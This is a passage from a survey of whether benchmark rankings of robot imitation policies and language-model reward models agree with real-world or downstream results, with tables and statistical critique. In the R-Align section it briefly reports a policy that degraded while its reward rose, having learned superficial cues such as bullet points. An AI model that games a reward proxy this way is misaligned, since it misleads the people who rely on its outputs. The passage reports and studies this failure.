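Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built an early suite that systematically separated the two settings. In its eight tasks, a simulated robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat surface, for example to gather all the blocks that match a coloured region. People demonstrated each task ten times from one fixed arrangement. The trained policies were then tested on that arrangement and on versions with new block positions, colours or shapes. Every episode of a task has the same length, so its ending gives no hint about the goal.

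These are the average scores, where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means doing as well as a perfect demonstrator:

| Algorithm | Original | Objects moved slightly | Random positions | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| WGAIL-GP, a variant of GAIL | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

GAIL loses more than two thirds of its score when positions are randomised, but it still ranks first. New colours lower the scores of both GAIL and BC by less, yet they put BC ahead, so the size of a drop in score is a poor guide to whether the ranking changes.

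The order also depended on training choices unrelated to the test. Toyer and colleagues trained both algorithms on randomly distorted images, which usually makes a policy less sensitive to small visual changes. Without the distortions, BC led GAIL even in the original arrangement, by 0.55 to 0.44. Removing them changed the gap between the two algorithms about as much as the new colours did.

### LIBERO and its ceiling

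Bo Liu, Yifeng Zhu and colleagues released LIBERO in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Researchers now use it mostly to compare vision-language-action models. In the standard test, a policy trains on demonstrations of 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and then gets 50 attempts at each of the same tasks. According to *LIBERO-PRO*, the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions.

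Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released policies through the whole test three times. All six succeeded in 96.5% to 98.1% of attempts, a range of only 1.6 points. One run has 2,000 attempts, so at a success rate of 97%, the difference between two policies in a single run has a 95% interval of about ±1.1 points. The best result that *ΔWAM* (2026) cites is 98.6%, which leaves little room to distinguish future policies either.

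### What the altered versions do to the order

The most detailed altered version comes from Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*. They made 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change, and tested ten released policies on them without further training. Comparing the published scores with the original ranking gives:

| Change | Average success (%) | Tau with the original ranking |
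|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 1 |
| Instruction reworded | 62.8 | 0.87 |
| Different lighting | 67.1 | 0.78 |
| Different background | 71.6 | 0.60 |
| Objects added or moved | 58.5 | 0.53 |
| Blur and other image noise | 49.1 | 0.47 |
| Camera moved | 26.1 | 0.42 |
| Robot starts in a different pose | 26.6 | 0.20 |
| All variants | 49.9 | 0.64 |

Across all the variants, 8 of the 45 pairs of policies change order. Three of these pairs are among the top three policies, which had been within half a point of one another. Another four involve π0-FAST, which rises from eighth place to fourth. Without it, tau is 0.78. The figures also depend on which policies Fei's team included, since five of the ten are versions of OpenVLA.

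Some of the changes in ranking have a simple cause. Fei's team tested OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera. On the original tasks, it scores 97.1% with the wrist camera and 95.3% without it. When the external camera moves, the scores fall to 56.4% and 10.4%, a much wider gap, because the wrist camera still shows the same view. But when the robot starts in a different pose, the version without the wrist camera does better, by 38.7% to 31.9%. Which version is preferable depends on what will vary where the robot works, and both results could occur even if no one had adapted a method to LIBERO.

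Fei and colleagues removed task variants that most policies had solved, which could exaggerate the falls in score. The effect seems small. Before the removal, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with the camera moved, and tau was 0.47 for changes to the camera and 0.24 for changes to the robot's pose.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with their six newer policies. On the original tasks, π0.5 and FastWAM are practically tied for last place, at 96.5% and 96.6%. On the altered tasks (leaving out reworded instructions), π0.5 comes first with 85.3% and FastWAM last with 70.7%. Tau between the two rankings of all six policies is at most 0.07. The original scores were so close that they hardly ranked the policies, so the low tau does not show that a clear ranking broke down. In a separate test with reworded instructions, the policies' scores also differed, by up to 31 points.

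Scores on the altered tasks are rising. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the policy ABot-M0 scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus without further training, a loss of 16.8 points compared with an average of 41 in 2025. The best total in *ΔWAM* is 87.8%, while the best of the ten policies in 2025 scored 69.6% before any retraining.

### Simulated and real robots

A ranking could hold through all these changes in simulation and still not hold on a physical robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, using SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot setups. They ran policies trained on real demonstrations both on the robots and in the copies. To make the copies look like the real setups, they pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the robot and the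 objects.

They measured agreement in two ways. The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) looks at pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order and asks how much that matters:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; v_{ij}\,|R_i - R_j|.$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if policies $i$ and $j$ rank in a different order in simulation than on the real robot, and 0 otherwise. Unlike tau, this measure hardly penalises swapping two policies whose real success rates are close.

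For six policies on three kinds of task, $r$ averaged 0.92 and MMRV 0.056. Ranking the policies by how accurately they predicted held-out demonstrations was far worse, with an $r$ of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. Kim and colleagues also found that prediction error is a poor guide to success.

Six policies are very few for estimating a correlation. A standard approximation for the 95% interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\right),$$

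which for $r = 0.92$ and $N = 6$ runs from about 0.45 to 0.99. Even this may be too favourable, since three of the six policies were the same network at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Almost any test can tell a beginner from a finished policy.

*AutoEval* (2025) describes a later policy, Open-π0, that did very poorly in SIMPLER's simulated version of putting an eggplant in a sink but often succeeded on the real robot. Li's team had already seen that the simulated robot arm's colouring could make a policy fail. Another policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded at one simulated task with the original colouring, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the adjusted colourings. When a simulator's flaws hurt some policies more than others, they can affect the ranking even if the policies learned equally well.

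### RoboArena as a reference

Checking a simulator's ranking of policies against real robots requires a ranking made on real robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) produced one from comparisons by evaluators at seven universities, all using the same kind of robot arm. Each evaluator received two policies without knowing which they were, chose a scene and a task, ran both policies from closely matched starting positions and said which did better. The simplest way to turn such choices into a ranking is to fit the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for people's choices between clips, replacing a clip's total reward with an ability score for each policy. *RoboArena* also tried a version that lets a policy's ability differ between kinds of task, and this version gave the most accurate ranking.

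The evaluators made 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. After each one, they ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and used all the runs to produce a reference ranking. The paired comparisons gave a ranking closer to this reference than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy did. The evaluation somewhat favored the paired comparisons, because the reference uses the same tasks and includes the same runs. Still, the result suggests that a small fixed set of tasks can misrank policies even when every test uses a real robot.

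Several teams have since checked their simulators against RoboArena. *RoboLab* (2026) compares success in ordinary simulated tasks, while *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the simulator with a neural network that generates video of what the robot's actions would cause. The table adds the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of scores, and the approximate interval for $r$:

| Simulator | Policies | Pearson $r$ | 95% interval | Spearman |
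|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, by Li and colleagues | 6 | 0.92 | 0.45 to 0.99 | not given |
| *RoboLab* | 4 | 0.68 | −0.81 to 0.99 | 1.00 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.97 |

RoboLab's perfect order covers only four policies, which would fall into a given order by chance once in 24 tries. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) made a smaller check, with three policies on one task. Two succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and one failed in both.

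One very weak policy can also create a high correlation. Suppose six policies have success rates that vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, with no relation between their simulated and real results. If a seventh is 45 points below their average in both, the correlation across all seven is 0.92, although the simulated results don't help rank the six that anyone would consider using. *AnyRank* (2026) reports this problem with RoboArena's seven policies. One of them, PG-Bin, is far worse than the rest, and including it makes the overall correlation high. Neither a small set of real test runs nor a video-generating simulator predicted the order of the other six well.

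That seems to conflict with RoboWorld's result, but AnyRank's simulated test used only 40 scenes, and RoboWorld's agreement with the real robots improved with more trials. The two tests also used different simulators and policies. RoboWorld is good evidence that a learned simulator can separate policies that differ widely in quality, but weaker evidence that it can rank policies of similar quality.

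Agreement may also depend on the task. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated results for picking up objects correlated at 0.96 with 752 real results. The agreement was less certain for opening and closing things, partly because there were fewer real runs.

Most of these tests check whether a simulator can rank finished policies. *MESA* (2026) comes closer to ranking methods, because it trains each policy design further on demonstrations from its own simulated tasks. π0.5 and π0-FAST were the strongest policies on both MESA and RoboArena, while π0 and another policy, PG-FM, ranked in opposite orders on the two. This extra training was necessary because policies trained only on real data succeeded too rarely in MESA to be ranked.

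Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used a little retraining in *PolaRiS*, but only to help policies handle the appearance of simulated images. They turned short videos of real rooms into simulated scenes, and policies' results in these scenes had an average correlation of 0.9 with their success in the real rooms. Existing simulated benchmarks agreed much less well with real results, which Jain and colleagues attribute to differences in appearance and physics between simulated and real scenes. The high correlations therefore apply to simulators built to resemble particular robots and rooms. They are not evidence that rankings on LIBERO, or on an older suite such as *robomimic*, would hold on a physical robot.

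### Memorised scenes or adapted methods

The large drops in performance on altered LIBERO tasks may have occurred because the field adapted its methods to LIBERO, or because each policy memorised the scenes in its own training data.

*LIBERO-PRO* provides direct evidence of memorisation. When told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing that had been removed, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was replaced with a meaningless string of letters. Moving the objects far enough cut success rates from over 90% to almost zero. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 both scored zero. With only three policies, two of them tied at zero, the test provides little evidence about rankings.

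Fei and colleagues found something similar when they told OpenVLA-OFT to fetch a different object from the same scene. It usually went for the original object. On the tasks that involve picking out an object, it did about as well without an instruction as with one. A policy can succeed without following instructions if it can identify the task from the scene alone.

Memorisation can occur even on a benchmark the field has not adapted to. When MAGICAL was new, the robot in one of its tasks drove along much the same arc wherever it started. More varied data can reduce the problem without a new method. Fei's team trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds and other conditions. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate from a different starting pose, which the extra data did not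 vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

The scores show little sign that the leading policies rank highest because they adapted to LIBERO. If they did, they should lose more than the others when the tasks change. Percentage points are a misleading measure of this loss because the leaders started close to 100%, but the scale used earlier for ImageNet, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, corrects for this. Nine of Fei's ten policies lose between 1.4 and 1.8 on that scale, with no clear trend from the weakest to the strongest, and the tenth, π0-FAST, loses 0.8. As with ImageNet, adaptation could still have helped every policy equally.

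The two explanations can both be true. LIBERO does not penalise methods that produce memorising policies. If researchers publish what scores well there, they will have little reason to develop methods that avoid memorisation, and the field's methods may come to share that weakness.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to retrain the methods. Fei's main comparison, LIBERO-PRO and Wang's study all used released policies, so they changed the test but not the training data. A better experiment would build new tasks the way LIBERO's were built, record new demonstrations and train every method on them with equal tuning. If the policies had merely memorised their scenes, the methods should keep their LIBERO order on the new tasks, and their scores should fall again when those tasks are altered. If the methods had been tailored to LIBERO, those developed on it should rank lower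 on the new tasks than they did on LIBERO, even before any alteration. The new tasks would have to be harder than LIBERO's, or come with fewer demonstrations, because methods that all score 97% cannot be ranked.

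## Whether rankings of reward learning methods hold

Researchers publish two kinds of ranking for methods that learn from people's comparisons of outputs instead of from demonstrations. One compares methods for turning preferences into a policy. The other compares reward models, which are networks trained to score an output by how much people would probably prefer it. A ranking of reward models helps users only if it matches downstream performance, meaning the quality of the outputs people get when they use each model.

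### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, added adjustable faults to Christiano and colleagues' synthetic teacher. The altered teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{(1)}\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{(1)}\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{(2)}\right)},$$

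where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of a clip. A higher $\beta$ makes the teacher more consistent, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes it forget the start of a clip. They tested six teachers:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Chooses by the formula, with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
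| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$ |

Stoc, Mistake and Myopic err in different ways. Stoc picks the better clip 73% of the time when the total rewards differ by 1 and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. Mistake errs as often on obvious cases as on close ones. Myopic gives the first step of a 50-step clip less than 1% of the weight it gives the last.

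Lee and colleagues compared PrefPPO and PEBBLE on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. PEBBLE reuses old experience and rescores it whenever the reward network changes. Both methods began with the same free exploration, and the team tuned each separately for every task. PEBBLE did better in most environments, with especially large leads on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers.

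With only two methods, there is only one pair to rank, so this is limited evidence about whether rankings hold. The experiments on design choices within PEBBLE are a little more informative. On a four-legged robot, asking about the clips for which the network made its least confident ranking predictions worked better than asking about random clips, but choosing clips to cover a wide range of behaviour worked no better than random. Lee and colleagues concluded that the effects of such choices vary with the task.

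*RIME* (2024), a later method for noisy preferences, defines its teachers the same way. A method built to withstand a 10% rate of random errors may lose its lead with real people, who probably make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others.

### Training language models on preferences

For language models, the standard approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer trains a reward model $r$ on people's choices between answers, then uses PPO to train the language model to score highly without drifting far from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting, the ideal result is

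$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Solving this for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to skip the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, by minimising

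$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model doesn't disappear, because the ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ plays its part.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants and rivals, including these:

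| Method | How it differs from DPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, which limits overfitting |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs |
| ORPO | Combines copying good answers with a penalty for bad ones, without $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| SimPO | Scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, without $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
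| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Only copies good answers, like behavioural cloning |
| SGRPO | Has the model write new answers during training and reinforces the better ones |

(*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out several of these methods in a common notation.)

### The same comparison at four model sizes

The papers that introduced these methods used different models, data and tests. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran eight methods in one codebase on language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training problems came from the maths collection GSM8K, and the preference pairs came from the models' own answers, so no people judged them. These are the percentages of GSM8K test problems that five of the methods solved:

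| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

Nine of the ten pairs of methods change order between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.8. A developer who chose a method by testing on the smaller model would have rejected the one that ranked first on the larger model.

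Much of the reversal comes from formatting, however, because the test counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. This also explains the low score of the 3-billion-parameter model, which solves 62.9% of the problems under more lenient scoring. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO leads SFT by 9.4 points under strict scoring (85.8% to 76.4%) but by only 0.6 points under lenient scoring (80.9% to 80.3%). With 1,319 test problems, a gap that small could easily be chance.

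The settings may also have lowered SimPO's scores on the smaller models. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ for both DPO and SimPO, although $\beta$ multiplies a total over the whole answer in DPO and an average per token in SimPO. To reach SimPO's target margin of 0.5 with that $\beta$, the average log-probability per token must be 5 higher for the preferred answer, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable. Li didn't tune the methods separately, so the low scores may reflect these settings more than SimPO itself. But SimPO won at 7 billion parameters with the same settings, so they can't explain the whole pattern.

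Li had to train the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to have caused the reversal. A bug had also made supposedly separate runs use the same data order. After fixing it, Li retrained the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and confirmed the main findings there.

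The choice of test also matters. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO leads on GSM8K with 58.0%, 19.3 points ahead of SimPO. On MATH, a harder collection, SFT, SimPO, KTO, SGRPO and DPO all score between 26.5% and 27.0%. The rankings on the two tests have a tau of 0, but the MATH scores span only 0.5 points, less than the standard error of a single score (about 0.6 points). These models were trained only on GSM8K, so the result mostly shows that the training hardly affected other tests, not that a different method is better at harder maths.

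In a separate experiment, Li compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five runs each. Li corrected for the 19 tests by setting the significance threshold at $0.05/19 = 0.0026$, the kind of correction Salzberg had called for. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. But ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, so the experiment doesn't establish that changing the loss gains almost nothing. With five runs per method, even an uncorrected test would detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations only about a fifth of the time.

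Li also cites a 2025 study by Spangher and colleagues that ranked 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs. The study used only one model size, so it couldn't have shown whether the ranking changes with model size.

### How benchmarks score a reward model

The usual way to test a reward model is to show it answers of known quality and count how often it gives the best one the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe several such benchmarks along with their own:

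| Benchmark | What the reward model has to tell apart |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | A better and a worse answer, on prompts mostly taken from existing tests |
| RM-Bench | Better and worse answers on RewardBench's prompts, varied in length and style |
| PPE, human preference | Answers that users of the website Chatbot Arena preferred or rejected |
| PPE, correctness | Right and wrong answers to questions from five standard tests |
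| RewardBench 2 | One good answer and three bad ones, mostly on unpublished prompts from real users |

Random guessing scores 50% when there are two answers to choose from and 25% when there are four. RewardBench 2 covers six domains: factuality, maths, safety, following precise instructions, staying on topic (Focus) and questions with several right answers (Ties). If a Ties prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, a reward model should score every correct colour above any wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

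Malik and colleagues first tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict downstream performance in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt and seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills, the correlation between the scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

That figure depends on which model wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak one, Tulu 3 8B SFT. When they tried stronger models, more of the 16 answers were right, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked.

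### Nine reward models, two uses

They also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, then averaged the trained policy's scores on nine tests. Nine of these reward models were both good and closely matched to the policy:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
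| 5 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

RewardBench 2 and best-of-N rank 26 of the 36 pairs in the same order and 9 in the opposite order, with one tie, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.47. RewardBench 2 and PPO rank 13 pairs in the same order and 22 in the opposite order, which gives a tau of −0.25.

The negative figure could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that better reward models train worse policies. The PPO scores span only 1.2 points. Reward models 4 and 7 had the same listed training data and settings, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points, so ordinary variation between runs could produce most of the PPO order. If two rankings of nine models were unrelated, tau would have a standard deviation of 0.27, so −0.25 is within one standard deviation of zero and even 0.47 is within two.

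The other benchmarks do no better at predicting the PPO order. Their published scores for the same nine models give these values of tau:

| Benchmark | With best-of-N | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.61 | −0.17 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.47 | −0.25 |
| RM-Bench | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.22 | −0.28 |

For all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2's tau is 0.65 with best-of-N and −0.12 with PPO. This time noise can't explain the disagreement about PPO, because the policies' scores run from 38.0 to 60.7. The remaining eight models fall into two very different groups:

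| Group | Models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and on-policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Weak and on-policy | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Off-policy | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The weak models were trained on data with deliberately reversed preferences, and the benchmark correctly ranks them last. It therefore identifies bad reward models but doesn't show which of the good ones work better with PPO.

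### Why the best reward model trained a poor policy

Malik and colleagues call a reward model on-policy if it started from the same line of models as the policy and was trained on similar prompts. In reinforcement learning, the term normally means learning only from the current policy's behaviour. Three of the off-policy reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other two started from Tulu, like the policy, but were trained only on a different preference dataset, Skywork.

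Reward model 2 and an off-policy reward model were trained on the same preference data with the same settings, but the first started from Tulu and the second from Llama. The Llama version scored higher on RewardBench 2 (72.6 vs. 68.0) and in best-of-N sampling (56.4 vs. 53.8). But the policy trained with it scored 54.5, barely above its starting score of 54.1, while the policy trained with the Tulu version scored 60.4. A policy trained with another Llama version, which had the same listed settings, scored only slightly higher, at 55.8.

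Among the five off-policy models, the best-of-N order matches RewardBench 2, and the PPO order is the reverse. The gap between on-policy and off-policy models remained when the team reran the off-policy ones with a weaker penalty for drifting from the initial policy.

The choice of reward model can also decide whether PPO beats DPO, so a claim that either method is better needs to specify the reward model. A Tulu policy trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. With the nine strong on-policy reward models, PPO beat that score twice, tied once and fell short six times, always by less than a point. With the off-policy reward models, it scored 1.8 to 5.8 points lower than DPO. The comparison slightly favours PPO, because Malik and colleagues reported its best intermediate result over several settings.

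### Checking the reasons as well as the choice

Some reward models write out a comparison of two answers before choosing one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, suspected that these models often choose the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, someone describes a presentation that went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks the kinder of two replies, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to use more bullet points without becoming kinder.

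The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly equal accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%) on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. The language model Gemini 3 Pro compared the reward models' reasons with reference explanations. By this comparison, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B for 40%.

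Lai and colleagues then calculated how well two measures predicted the average quality of the trained policies. Label accuracy counts right choices, while the fidelity score counts only right choices with sound reasons. The correlations appear to cover seven reward models, six of which have published policy scores, so the last two rows leave out the seventh, RRM-32B:

| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preference |
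|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, all models | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Fidelity score, all models | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A single reward model, RRM-32B, thus accounts for most of the contrast. Without it, label accuracy predicts policy quality fairly well, and the fidelity score keeps a smaller advantage on all three benchmarks. RRM-32B is still a real failure that label accuracy did not predict, and predicting such failures is a good reason to have a benchmark. But with only seven models, the correlation of 0.366 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.53 to 0.88.

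Two of the seven reward models were also trained with a reward for giving sound reasons, as judged by a different language model, and the larger of the two produced the best policy. This supports the training method, but the experiment would be a more convincing test of the fidelity score if it used reward models that other groups had built for other purposes. All the policies started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, so the experiment can't show whether the score would detect the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found between reward models and policies.

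### Personal preferences and counselling

Benchmarks for narrower uses have similar problems. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. The Spearman correlation between its ranking of six reward models and their ranking by downstream performance was 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

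These results depend heavily on one of the six reward models, the smallest InternLM2, which came last on the benchmark and second in both downstream rankings. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are robust because each model's accuracy is measured on about a thousand comparisons per domain. That many comparisons make each accuracy fairly precise, but the correlations are still imprecise because they are calculated across only six models.

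Unlike in the RewardBench 2 experiments, best-of-N and PPO gave almost the same order of the six reward models here, with only one pair swapped. The policy was a small Qwen model and none of the reward models came from the Qwen family, so all six were off-policy in Malik and colleagues' terms. A mismatch with the policy was therefore less likely to change their order. With two of the reward models, PPO still lowered the policy's average score.

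A change of subject can also reorder reward models. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested them on dialogues from cognitive behavioural therapy. Four reward models appear both there and in the published list of top scores on RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 (%) | Counselling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 59.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 72.3 |
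| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 72.8 | 76.7 |

Tau between the two benchmarks' rankings of these four models is −0.67. The model that leads on RewardBench 2 comes 14th of 16 on the counselling benchmark, and the one that ranks last of the four on RewardBench 2 comes first. The counselling benchmark has nearly 14,000 test cases, so the gaps are much too wide to be due to chance. But they may not all reflect how well the models judge therapy. The right answer is always the counsellor's line from the original case, while the wrong ones are written by language models told to include a subtle fault, so a reward model that scores the style of machine-written text higher would lose points.

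Zhou and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts best-of-N results in counselling better than RewardBench 2 does, with Spearman correlations of 0.70 and 0.63. Their p-values imply that they tested only nine reward models, far too few to show that the two correlations differ. They also judged the chosen replies by their similarity to the counsellor's own words, which favours a benchmark that treats those words as the right answer.

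### Training data that suits the benchmark

The clearest signs that reward models have been adapted to a benchmark are in their training data. Some prompts in the first version of the Skywork preference data overlapped with RewardBench's, and the Skywork team released a cleaned version in 2024. On RewardBench 2, which has different prompts, the original Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8% and its second version 75.3%, so removing the overlap hardly changed the model's performance on new prompts. This comparison doesn't show how much the overlap raised its score on the original RewardBench.

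Data can also suit a benchmark without containing its prompts. Malik and colleagues describe the Skywork collection as 80,000 preferences selected from existing datasets to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks. Their results include three reward models that differ mainly in whether they learned from this collection or from Tulu's own preference data:

| Preference data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
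|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, first run | 78.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, second run | 78.7 | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The Skywork data raise the RewardBench score by more than eight points but reduce downstream performance in both uses. Adaptation to the benchmark would produce this pattern.

Memorised prompts can't be the whole cause, because the Skywork version also leads on RewardBench 2. Its advantage there comes mainly from the Focus domain. Among the best Tulu-based reward models for each collection, the one trained on Skywork data scores 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on factuality, while the one trained on Tulu data scores 71.3% and 74.3%. Leaving Focus out of the average would put the Tulu data ahead, by 61.9% to 61.3%. The downstream tests included factual questions but nothing much like Focus. So models trained on the two collections have different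 strengths, and which collection ranks higher depends on how the benchmark weights its domains. This supports the view that there is no single ranking, although the Skywork team may still have chosen data with RewardBench's weights in mind.

Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other groups' reward models than for their own. They see this as a possible sign that outside developers had fitted their models to the first version. But other groups' models differ from one another in more ways, which could weaken the agreement even if no developer had done this.

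### Ranking a reward model without its policy

Benchmarks should predict best-of-N results better than PPO results, because accuracy on most of these benchmarks and best-of-N sampling both depend only on which answer gets the highest score. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would change neither. But in the formula for the ideal policy, multiplying $r$ by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty $\beta$ by ten, which lets the policy drift much further from its starting point. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore train very different policies. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that training depends on the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's answers, as well as on the reward model's accuracy.

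PPO also changes the answers that the reward model scores. A benchmark's answers are fixed, and best-of-N sampling draws all its answers from an unchanged language model. PPO moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including answers unlike any in the benchmark. The policy trained with RRM-32B got worse while its reward rose, even though RRM-32B was highly accurate on fixed answers.

Even when a benchmark's answers are fixed, its results can favour some reward models depending on which language models wrote those answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from the language model they started from, or from its relatives, and therefore drew RewardBench 2's answers from 20 models.

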